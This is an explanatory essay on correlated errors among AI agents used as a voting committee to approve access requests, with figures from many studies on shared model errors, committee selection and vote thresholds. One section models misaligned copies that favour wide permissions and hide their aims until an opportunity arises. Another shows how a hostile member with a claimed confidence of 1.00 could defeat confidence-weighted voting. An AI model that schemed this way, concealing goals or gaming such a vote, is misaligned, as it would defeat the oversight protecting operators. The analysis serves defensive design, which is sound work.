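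Giving copies different roles or personas reduces the correlation between their errors somewhat more than changing the temperature does. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had five copies of a model act as medical specialists and propose diagnoses. With one Qwen model, the errors of two agents correlated at 0.690 when persona and temperature were the same, 0.677 when only the temperature differed, and 0.648 when the persona differed. A Gemma model showed a similar drop, from 0.667 to 0.644. For seven reviewers, a drop from 0.690 to 0.648 would raise the effective size from 1.36 to 1.43.

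The specialists' final lists still contained more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent's on every model except the smallest, usually by four to twelve percentage points. This is probably because the procedure pools every specialist's suggestions before the copies rank them, so a diagnosis is considered even if only one copy proposes it. So roles can widen a search without making the votes much more independent.

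Copies given opposing roles can still make similar errors. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as an expert in the subject. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86, the highest being between the advocate and the expert. On these figures, the three copies are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges.

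Ji then used an automated search to improve the wording of the three roles. One rewrite of the sceptic's instructions raised accuracy by about five points in two comparisons, although the first result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of alternatives tried. Of 120 test items, 49 stayed wrong under every version of the prompts. Some of those items may be hard or wrongly labelled, and all three agents shared their evidence as well as their weights, so the number doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Still, it suggests that an operator can't remove most of the shared error by rewording roles.

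Instructions that change an agent's method may help more than instructions that change its character. One test in the Fermi study gave each agent its own procedure, such as comparing the unknown quantity with a familiar one or narrowing it between an upper and a lower bound. The team's error fell by 4.6% and the question-level part fell by 10%. The improvement was not significant after correction for the six prompt changes the researchers tried, and the agents ran on five different models, so the evidence for copies is suggestive at most. Among the seven reviewers, one could trace every permission the account would gain while another starts from the protected part of the system and works outwards.

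*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product descriptions. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of related models and 0.34 between families, and the paper concludes that another prompt adds little compared with another model family.

The documents that copies read can matter more than how the operator addresses them. Copies that discuss a request can point out details in the documents they share, but they can't supply a document that none of them has. If one copy reviews the request using a diagram of the system and another uses a current record of the running system, an outdated diagram won't mislead both. Their errors of interpretation will still be correlated, because both copies have the same weights.

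Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes a model's weights, so the resulting models are no longer exact copies, but they still inherit most of what the original learned. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that even changing the training seed, prompt style or model family did not eliminate shared errors, and its ten judges had an effective size of 3.51. An operator can reasonably count fine-tuned versions of one model as more than one member, but only tests on the relevant kind of request can show how much more.

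### Copies of a misaligned model

All these measurements concern mistakes. For goals that come from training there are no comparable data, but a simple probability model shows what sharing a training process could do. Suppose the shared training turns out badly with probability 0.10, in which case it tends to produce misaligned members. Each member departs from the shared outcome with probability 0.05, independently of the others, perhaps because of separate fine-tuning. A member is then misaligned with probability

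0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

If the training turned out badly, at least four of the seven members are misaligned in 99.98% of cases. If it turned out well, this happens in 0.02% of cases. The overall chance of a misaligned majority is therefore 10.0%. Seven independent members, each with the same 14% chance of being misaligned, would have a misaligned majority only 0.94% of the time.

| Misaligned members among seven | Shared training | Independent members |
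|---|---:|---:|
| At least one | 37% | 65% |
| At least three | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| At least four | 10.0% | 0.94% |
| At least five | 9.96% | 0.09% |
| All seven | 7.0% | 0.0001% |

A higher threshold gives much more protection if members are independent, but almost no more if they share training, unless the rule requires unanimity. Even unanimity leaves a 7% risk with shared training. In about one group in ten, three or more members are misaligned, which exceeds the limit of f = 2.

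The first row shows the opposite result. If a single misaligned reviewer could cause the harm alone, for example by leaking a password, the group with shared training would be safer, because its bad members tend to occur together. Independence is an advantage only when the procedure can stop a few bad members from causing harm. The probabilities are invented, and exact copies with the same instructions would presumably depart from the shared outcome less than 5% of the time, which would make their votes even less informative.

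This model treats misalignment as a stable property of a member, which may not fit how AI models misbehave. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, a consistent tendency towards the same wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Failures due to bias resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, while those due to variance resemble industrial accidents. In an artificial test environment, variance came to dominate as models grew. If real agents' bad actions are mostly of this inconsistent kind, copies will seldom take the same bad action together, and a vote among them will stop many such actions, but it will give no such protection against a consistent goal.

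Similar systems might be aligned or misaligned together even when they aren't exact copies. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer has reason to run many copies instead of training a new model for each job. Other organisations will usually find it cheaper to license that model than to build a rival. Those that do build one may imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. If developers also use each generation of models to help build the next, alignment or misalignment may carry over. Under these conditions, an operator would rarely have the aligned majority that deVadoss and Artzt's proposal needs to outvote a misaligned minority.

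One weak step in this argument is inferring similar goals from similar training methods. Developers fine-tune models on different data for different tasks, and if alignment depends heavily on that stage, models with a common origin could end up with different goals. Defenders can answer that fine-tuning a very general model mostly directs abilities it already has and leaves its underlying goals alone. The two sides disagree about when in training a model's goals form, and the right value for the 5% figure in the probability model depends on the answer.

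Developers may also learn from early failures and change their methods, so that models released at different times differ in alignment. But they can learn only from failures they can see. If misaligned copies all behave well until the same opportunity arises, developers would have little to learn from, although a less capable model might fail to hide its aims and reveal the problem earlier.

Misaligned reviewers don't have to cooperate to approve the access request. If all seven have the same tendency to favour wide permissions, each can vote for it without exchanging messages with the others. The request can therefore pass even if similar systems wouldn't cooperate. Some people doubt that they would, since humans are also built alike and often fail to reach agreements. Two identical agents could also compete if each wants resources for itself.

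## Choosing members from different models

If copies of a model share their errors, an operator can fill the group with models from different developers instead. Engineers tried the same idea with ordinary software decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to one specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority output counts as correct. The method works well only if the separately written programs fail independently.

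Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures at the same rates would have produced, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

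Using two universities didn't prevent this. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. The experiment covered one small application, and some supporters of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described the work inaccurately.

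### How often different models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards. One, from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available models, contains answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, from Stanford's HELM, contains answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

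Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right. To exclude this kind of agreement, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. HELM questions have three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which puts chance agreement at 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. However, some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than chance.

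Models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with architecture information. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the difference was 5.0 points. An operator who picks each developer's best model therefore loses some of the independence gained by using separate developers.

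Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

This measure doesn't apply directly to the seven reviewers. They can only approve or refuse, so any two that misjudge an unsafe request give the same wrong answer. The operator instead needs to know how often two models err on the same request.

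### Adjusting for accuracy

An older measure, error consistency, addresses this by comparing how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often their accuracy alone would make them match. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an 82% match between models of that accuracy would be no sign of similarity.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this into a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

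CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with m options, if the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is

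p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If the models give the same answer 83% of the time, CAPA is (0.83 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.51, compared with 0 for independent models.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, but CAPA doesn't. CAPA also accounts for confidence. A model that gives "approve" a 99% probability and one that gives it 51% return the same verdict, but the second could easily have returned the opposite one. When there are only two options and the operator records only the verdicts, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency, so the simpler measure is enough for reviewers who vote to approve or refuse.

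Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, although the two studies used different measures. But both used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or earlier.

### When one model judges another

Similarity also matters if a member checks another agent's work. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers to mark those of other models. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

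In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models marked written answers without seeing the solutions. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The researchers caution that this is a correlation and doesn't show that similarity causes the leniency. Still, an operator who wants one agent to check another's analysis of the access request has reason to measure how similar the two models are, because even a judge from a different developer may share the author's mistakes.

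### Models released in 2026

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pool of 15 models, errors on a mixture of standard tests had a correlation of 0.528 between models from the same developer and 0.459 between models from different developers. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.402 and 0.380. Mixing developers therefore helped only slightly. At the standard-test correlations, a group of seven models from one developer would have an effective size of 1.7 independent members, compared with 1.9 for seven models from different developers.

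Chen also ran 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with short answers that a program can grade. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%. Neither a vote nor a program that picks the best model for each question can get those problems right. Chen calculated that, given the correlation between each pair of models, all 67 should fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed rate. Pairwise figures can therefore understate how often every model fails at once, as the previous section illustrated with invented numbers.

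Chen's paper is a single-author company preprint, and its estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 events. The true rate is probably between 3.0% and 8.1%. Some of the 17 could also be due to errors in the answer key, since a problem with a wrong key looks like one that every model gets wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions to answer without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

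The vote was more accurate than the average member, which scored about 0.75, but less accurate than the best one, partly because some members were weak. Weak members can't explain most of the shortfall, though. If 15 models with an average accuracy of 0.75 had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Committees of strong models may also share more of their errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four groups of three models on clinical questions. When the models also received retrieved documents, the group of the most capable models gave the same wrong answer on 9.0% of questions, compared with an average of 6.5% across the four groups.

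### Shared errors or hard questions

These results may also arise because some questions are harder than others, so even models with nothing in common would tend to fail on the same ones. Knight and Leveson had already suggested this for their programs. When they asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, analyzed records of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between two models was 0.498. Zinner then fitted a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With these differences between questions accounted for, the median correlation between two models' errors was −0.018, or practically zero. In a second test, ten models answered 1,500 new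 questions, and a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models of different families.

The study is self-published and lists a bot as co-author. Its large comparison covers only 4.2% of the possible pairs of models, because the rest had too few questions in common. The released data aren't enough to rerun the whole analysis. Zinner acknowledges these limits.

A deeper problem is that the method infers a question's difficulty from the models' own failures. If most models had learned the same misconception from the same texts, the method would count every question that touched on it as hard. Adjusting for difficulty would then also remove the misconception's effect from the correlation. A correlation near zero therefore can't show that the models' errors have no common cause, and Zinner doesn't claim that it does.

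Goel and colleagues report that difficulty was not a significant confounder, which appears to conflict with Zinner's explanation. Both could be right, because Goel and colleagues were explaining why similarity rises with capability, while Zinner was explaining why models fail together as much as they do.

Of the ten questions in the Colombian benchmark that the fewest models answered correctly, four had problems that replacing one model with another would not have fixed. Two depended on a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

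Even if Zinner is right about the cause, the seven reviewers are no safer. Knight and Leveson wrote that from an operational viewpoint "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". In the previous section's example, a fifth of the unsafe requests were confusing, and each reviewer's verdict on those was a separate coin toss. An adjustment like Zinner's would show no correlation, because the errors are independent once the confusing requests are accounted for. Yet five or more reviewers would still endorse 4.5% of the unsafe requests.

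The right remedy depends on why the reviewers make mistakes. Adding reviewers helps if confusing requests cause each one to err independently, but if they all share a misconception, the operator needs a model that lacks it or evidence that corrects it.

The votes offer a partial clue to the cause of an error, because a committee tends to split when its members are guessing at a hard question and is unanimous when they share a strong misconception. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. That advice is hard to apply alone, because most unanimous votes are right. On the Colombian questions, all fifteen models were right 31% of the time and all wrong 1.6% of the time.

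### Selecting members by joint error

A model's developer is a weak guide to which other models it fails with. When Zinner grouped models by their failures, the groups hardly matched the developers. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models gives the best group when errors are independent, but not in general when errors are correlated.

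Suppose an operator requires two reviewers to approve each request, and tests three candidates on 1,000 requests known to be unsafe. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Developer | Wrong approvals | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | First | 60 | – | 50 | 15 |
| B | Second | 70 | 50 | – | 20 |
| C | First | 100 | 15 | 20 | – |

A and B have the best individual scores and come from different developers, so they are the best pair by both rules of thumb. Together they would let 50 unsafe requests through. A and C would let through only 15, although C is the least accurate candidate and has the same developer as A. The operator also has to test safe requests, because any pair that includes a model that refuses everything would let no unsafe requests through.

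For larger groups, Turkmen and colleagues build the committee one member at a time. They start with the most accurate model. At each later step they add the model j with the largest value of

I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S)

where Y is the correct answer, Xⱼ is the candidate's answer and X_S stands for the answers of the members already chosen. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the candidate's answer reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y. A model that repeats what the others already say adds little, however accurate it is.

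In a test with twelve models and 8,366 yes-or-no medical queries, the five-member committee chosen by the new procedure had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The four most accurate models all came from OpenAI. In one representative run, the procedure chose two of them and one model from each of three other developers.

A third method penalised overlap between the models' answers more heavily. It soon chose a model that was right only 66.8% of the time, and the group's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Adding much weaker members to increase diversity therefore isn't worthwhile. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a hiring market. Firms that used each developer's latest model hired the best applicants, even though those models were more alike than models picked at random.

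The improvement from 17.0% to 16.3% is small, and Turkmen and colleagues explain why selection can't achieve much more. In their statistical model, each member's tendency to err has a part that all members share. However many members the group has, its error rate can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is the error rate of each member, ρ is the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The twelve models had an average ρ of 0.55. If each erred 20% of the time, even an unlimited number of them would still be wrong on 12.8% of questions.

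Chen disputes the statistical model behind this floor because the same kind of model predicted too few total failures among the 67 AI models. It did reproduce the pattern of joint failures among Turkmen and colleagues' twelve AI models. The two results may be compatible, since Chen finds that the discrepancy grows with the size of the pool.

An operator with seven places to fill can avoid the dispute by counting joint failures. With a threshold of five and up to two Byzantine members, an unsafe request can pass if just three honest members endorse it. The operator should therefore look for the group in which three or more members endorse the same unsafe request least often. Twelve candidates can form 792 groups of seven, and a program can compare them all from one set of recorded answers without running the models again. The best of so many groups will have done well partly by luck, so the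 operator needs to confirm its result on a fresh set of requests.

### How many places one model can fill

A model that conceals an unwanted goal may pass every joint error test, because those tests measure mistakes. If all copies of one model have to count as Byzantine together, a seven-member group that tolerates two Byzantine members (f = 2) can give each model at most two places. The group then needs at least four different models to tolerate one bad model, and seven to tolerate any two. Limiting each provider to two places also helps with outages, because losing one provider still leaves at least the five reviewers that a decision requires.

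Using a different model for each member can make the group less accurate. The operator may have only three or four strong models to choose from, and filling the remaining places with weaker ones will make honest errors more common. Giving strong models two places each keeps the members accurate, but the group can then withstand only one bad model instead of two.

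## Choosing how votes are combined

After choosing the members, the operator needs a rule that turns their votes into a decision. The usual argument for majority voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group with an odd number of members that must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members err independently, then the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

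### Condorcet's jury theorem

A majority of seven members errs when three or fewer of them are right. If each is right 80% of the time, the chances that exactly none, one, two or three are right add up to

0.00001 + 0.00036 + 0.00430 + 0.02867 = 0.0333

so the majority errs about 3.3% of the time, compared with 20% for each member. Fortuna and Bertalanič give an upper limit on the majority's error for N members, exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For seven members this is a loose 28%, but every ten members added divide it by about six.

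The theorem also implies that when members are worse than chance, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. A member that is accurate overall can still be worse than chance on a particular request, such as the confusing one that each copy had a 60% chance of endorsing.

Shared errors also limit what voting can achieve. For copies of one model that answer a yes-or-no question separately, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that a majority vote can change accuracy by at most

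2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

where p̄ is the model's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between its copies' errors. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.9, no number of copies can raise or lower accuracy by more than 3.2 percentage points.

Errors are also correlated between different models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions, all with known correct verdicts. Between models of different families, the underlying tendencies to err had an average correlation of about 0.6. Li and Hai use the same formula for the error floor as Turkmen and colleagues. For members that are right 80% of the time, it implies that over most of the measured range of correlations,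 even a committee of unlimited size would err between 4% and 18% of the time, which is more often than a committee of seven independent members would.

### When wrong answers scatter

If a question has more than two possible answers, the operator can use a plurality vote, in which the answer with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. For example, if thirty members each have a 40% chance of being right, about twelve will choose the right answer. That answer wins easily if the other eighteen votes are spread evenly across nine wrong answers, which get about two each, but it loses eighteen to twelve if they all go to the same wrong answer.

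Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can vary widely when the answer is a number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose from twelve candidate solutions that one Qwen model had written. On all seven sets of problems, this scored higher than taking the Qwen model's most common answer, with gains of 0.5 to 20 percentage points. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it did as well as a perfect judge choosing from the same candidates. The paper attributes the advantage to less correlated errors.

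Plurality voting fails when most members choose the same wrong answer. This happened in the Colombian law benchmark, where the wrong option that failing models shared often looked attractive. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability there has to come from better models or better sources of law, not from consensus.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found the same limit when they polled models for truthful answers. Across five benchmarks, polling was not consistently more accurate than a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. They contrast this with mathematics and programming, where an outside check can filter out wrong answers. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same work, reports that the models often agreed on the same mistakes, both when forecasting and when answering questions.

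The seven reviewers can only approve or refuse, so those who are wrong all cast the same vote. An operator might recover some of the benefit of varied wrong answers by also asking each reviewer which parts of the system the account could reach. Reviewers who misread the diagram in different ways would then give different lists, even if they all voted to approve.

### What each threshold costs

A group of reviewers can err by approving an unsafe request or blocking a safe one. Requiring more votes for approval reduces unsafe approvals but blocks more safe requests. The table compares four rules for seven reviewers who each misjudge 20% of safe requests and 20% of unsafe ones. The last two columns assume that half of each reviewer's errors come from misconceptions all seven share, so they all misjudge the same one request in ten. The remaining errors are independent.

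| Approvals required | Unsafe approved, independent errors | Safe blocked, independent errors | Unsafe approved, half of errors shared | Safe blocked, half of errors shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 79% | 0.001% | 61% | 10% |
| Four (simple majority) | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Five (supermajority) | 0.5% | 15% | 10.0% | 13% |
| Seven (unanimity) | 0.001% | 79% | 10.0% | 61% |

A stricter voting rule blocks more safe requests. It makes the operator much safer if the agents' errors are independent, but barely safer if the errors are shared. With shared errors, moving from a simple majority to unanimity lowers wrong approvals only from 10.4% to 10.0%, while the share of safe requests that the group blocks rises from 10% to 61%.

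If every member must vote to approve or refuse, giving each member a veto is the same as requiring unanimity. The two rules differ when members may abstain, because an abstention prevents unanimity but doesn't count as a veto. Suppose each of seven reviewers objects to 5% of safe requests and abstains on another 15%, independently of the others. Unanimity blocks 79% of safe requests, while a simple majority with a veto for any member blocks about 31%. However, under the veto rule, a reviewer who is unsure about an unsafe request and abstains no longer stops it.

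A single hostile member can block every request if approval must be unanimous, and can pass every request if one approval is enough.

The best threshold also depends on how harmful each mistake is and how often unsafe requests arrive. Li and Hai combine these in one expression for the expected loss:

loss = share of safe requests blocked + κ × share of unsafe requests approved

κ is the ratio of unsafe to safe requests, multiplied by how many times worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. If 5% of requests are unsafe and approving one is a hundred times as bad as blocking a safe one, κ is (0.05 × 100) / 0.95, or 5.3. With independent errors, requiring five approvals is better than a simple majority, with a loss of 0.17 instead of 0.21. With half of the errors shared, the simple majority is slightly better, with a loss of 0.65 instead of 0.66, because the stricter threshold no longer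 prevents enough wrong approvals to outweigh the safe requests it blocks.

Li and Hai tested this approach by estimating each model's errors from half of their items and measuring the loss on the other half. A simple majority gave a loss of 60.25 units. Choosing the threshold based on the loss from each kind of mistake, while assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the two kinds of mistake by the loss they cause, which an operator can do before measuring any correlations. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

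Shared errors can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a divided one. If errors are independent, seven approvals in the example are about 16,000 times as likely for a safe request as for an unsafe one. If half of the errors are shared, they are only four times as likely, because a shared misconception leads every voter to approve an unsafe request. Under the same assumption, six approvals and one refusal are about 33,000 times as likely for a safe request, because the refusal rules out a misconception that sways every voter. Real misconceptions seldom sway everyone, but Li and Hai show that unanimity can also lose value in their model when errors on bad items are more correlated than errors on good ones.

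### Weighting members by accuracy

If some members are more accurate than others, the operator can give their votes more weight. When members' errors are independent, the best weight for a member with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). A member that is right 95% of the time then outweighs three members that are each right 70% of the time, but not four.

Suppose a group has one member with 95% accuracy and six with 70%, and each is equally accurate on safe and unsafe requests. With equal votes, the majority errs 8.0% of the time, compared with 5% for the best member. With the weights above, the group errs 3.9% of the time, so it approves about half as many unsafe requests and blocks about half as many safe ones as it does with equal votes.

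Weighting votes by accuracy makes the group more vulnerable if the accurate member turns hostile. When that member falsely approves unsafe requests, 26% of them get through with equal votes, because the other six members often make enough mistakes to complete a majority. With accuracy weights, 58% get through. The weights are based on each member's track record, which is weak evidence against hostility. They can also overcount copies, because three copies of an accurate model each receive a large weight for what may be one judgement.

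### Weighting members by confidence

A member's weight can instead depend on how confident it is about the current request. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that it keeps working when six of seven agents are malicious.

The method measures confidence in one of two ways. With a prompt-level probe, the agent reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. With a hidden-level probe, a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. Each agent then adopts the answer of a connected agent with higher confidence. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and uses the number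 of supporters only to break ties.

With the hidden-level probe, the group chose correctly on all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions in every communication network tested. The group did less well with the prompt-level probe. When every agent could message every other, it chose correctly on 90% of the mathematics questions but only 30% of the safety questions.

The "malicious" agents in these tests were weaker models. For the prompt-level probe, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. For the hidden-level probe, the honest agent was a Llama 3.1 model and the others were an older Llama 3 model of the same size. Zheng and colleagues picked questions that the stronger model tended to answer correctly and the weaker one incorrectly. The weaker models' errors were unintentional, which makes them epistemic faults under He and Yu's definitions. In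 the fully connected mathematics test with the prompt-level probe, 70% of all the agents' first answers were correct, so at least 65% of the "malicious" agents' first answers must have been correct.

The result therefore doesn't contradict the limit of one third, which only rules out a procedure that can withstand *every* possible behaviour by a third or more of the members. A procedure may still cope with one mild kind of fault in most of them. Six truly hostile agents could all give the same wrong answer and otherwise behave exactly like honest agents, showing the same signs of confidence. The group would then look just like one in which six honest agents disagree with a single hostile one.

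If members report their own confidence, one hostile member can defeat the rule. Suppose six honest reviewers refuse the access request with a confidence of 0.90 and a hostile one approves it with a claimed confidence of 1.00. If all seven are connected, the six adopt the hostile reviewer's answer in the first stage, and the group approves unanimously. Without that stage the hostile reviewer would still win, because the rule compares the average confidence for each answer, 1.00 against 0.90, and ignores how many reviewers gave it.

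The hidden-level probe is harder to fool if the operator runs the models and reads their activations directly. An agent on someone else's machine could still send any number. A classifier trained on honest mistakes also may not recognise a deliberately false answer.

Even when a member is honest, its stated confidence is an unreliable way to weight its vote. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate the same fixed answers under equivalent prompts, and the change in wording alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. Measuring confidence by asking a model again has the same weakness as polling copies of it, because the model can repeat its mistakes. Three further attempts by the same model all agreed with four of nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and two of eight from Claude Sonnet.

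### Three conditions on the threshold

He and Yu return to counting equal votes and ask which thresholds tolerate both honest errors and Byzantine members. They define two numbers in addition to N, f and q. The number e is the largest number of rule-following members that will endorse the same unsafe request. The number u is the largest number of rule-following members whose votes on a safe request will be unusable, because those members refuse, abstain, answer too late or return something that software can't match with the other votes. The operator has to estimate both from tests.

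An unsafe request can collect at most f endorsements from Byzantine members and e from mistaken ones. To stop it, the threshold must be higher than their sum:

q > f + e

Solved for q, the earlier overlap condition that rules out conflicting decisions is

q > (N + f) / 2

Honest mistakes don't affect the overlap, so e doesn't appear here.

A safe request can count on N − f − u endorsements, since the Byzantine members may stay silent and u of the others may be unusable. The threshold can't be higher than that:

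q ≤ N − f − u

With seven reviewers, f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1, the threshold q must be more than 3 to stop unsafe requests, more than 4 to prevent conflicting decisions, and at most 5 to let safe requests through. Only q = 5 meets all three conditions. It still does if e rises to 3, but if e is 4, no threshold works, because q would have to be both more than 5 and at most 5. The operator would then have to accept either that some unsafe requests will pass or that some safe ones will never get enough votes.

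An eighth reviewer solves this only if it adds nothing to e or u. Then q = 6 works. If the eighth reviewer is a copy that shares the others' error, e becomes 5 and the threshold must be more than 6 and at most 6, which is impossible. Each further such copy raises both limits by one, so adding more never makes a threshold possible. He and Yu give an invented example in which seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so the threshold would have to be more than 6 and at most 4.

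The third condition also requires u to be zero in the original group of seven, where f = 2 and q = 5. If both Byzantine reviewers stay silent, a single honest reviewer that times out can block a safe request. Tolerating one such reviewer requires a group of nine with a threshold of six.

e and u depend on the reviewers' accuracy as well as their similarity. Suppose one of seven reviewers is hostile and the other six err independently on 20% of requests. With q = 5, an unsafe request passes if at least four of the six endorse it, which happens 1.7% of the time. But if the hostile reviewer withholds its vote, a safe request fails whenever two or more of the six misjudge it, which happens 34% of the time. Reviewers like these give fair protection against unsafe requests, but they err too often to justify assuming that u is 1.

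Unlike the protection against conflicting decisions, the other two guarantees hold only with a stated probability. If e and u each hold with 95% probability, then both hold at least 90% of the time, by He and Yu's calculation.

### Requiring diversity within the quorum

A quorum can meet its vote threshold and still consist entirely of similar members. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that limits how similar the reviewers of each request may be.

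Software first scores how much harm the requested change could do, based on how much of the system the change affects, what privileges it needs, whether anyone can undo it and how sensitive the data are. The score uses the largest of these risks, so a low risk in one area can't offset a high risk in another, and it rises when evidence is missing. The prototype sent riskier changes to larger panels, of two, four or seven reviewers.

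A fixed procedure then selects the panel. It gives priority to reviewers with a good record in the relevant field, limits how many share a model family or a role, and rejects any pair whose past errors are too correlated. The correlation limit becomes stricter as the risk rises. The component that carries out the change repeats the selection, so if the software that collects the votes is compromised, it can't substitute its own panel.

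The panel approves a change if

the sum of wᵢcᵢ over the approving reviewers ≥ τ

where wᵢ is a reviewer's weight, cᵢ is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold that rises with risk. Certain reviewers, such as a security auditor, can also veto a change if they reject it with high confidence. Each signature covers the current state of the system as well as the request and the evidence, so an approval expires once that state changes.

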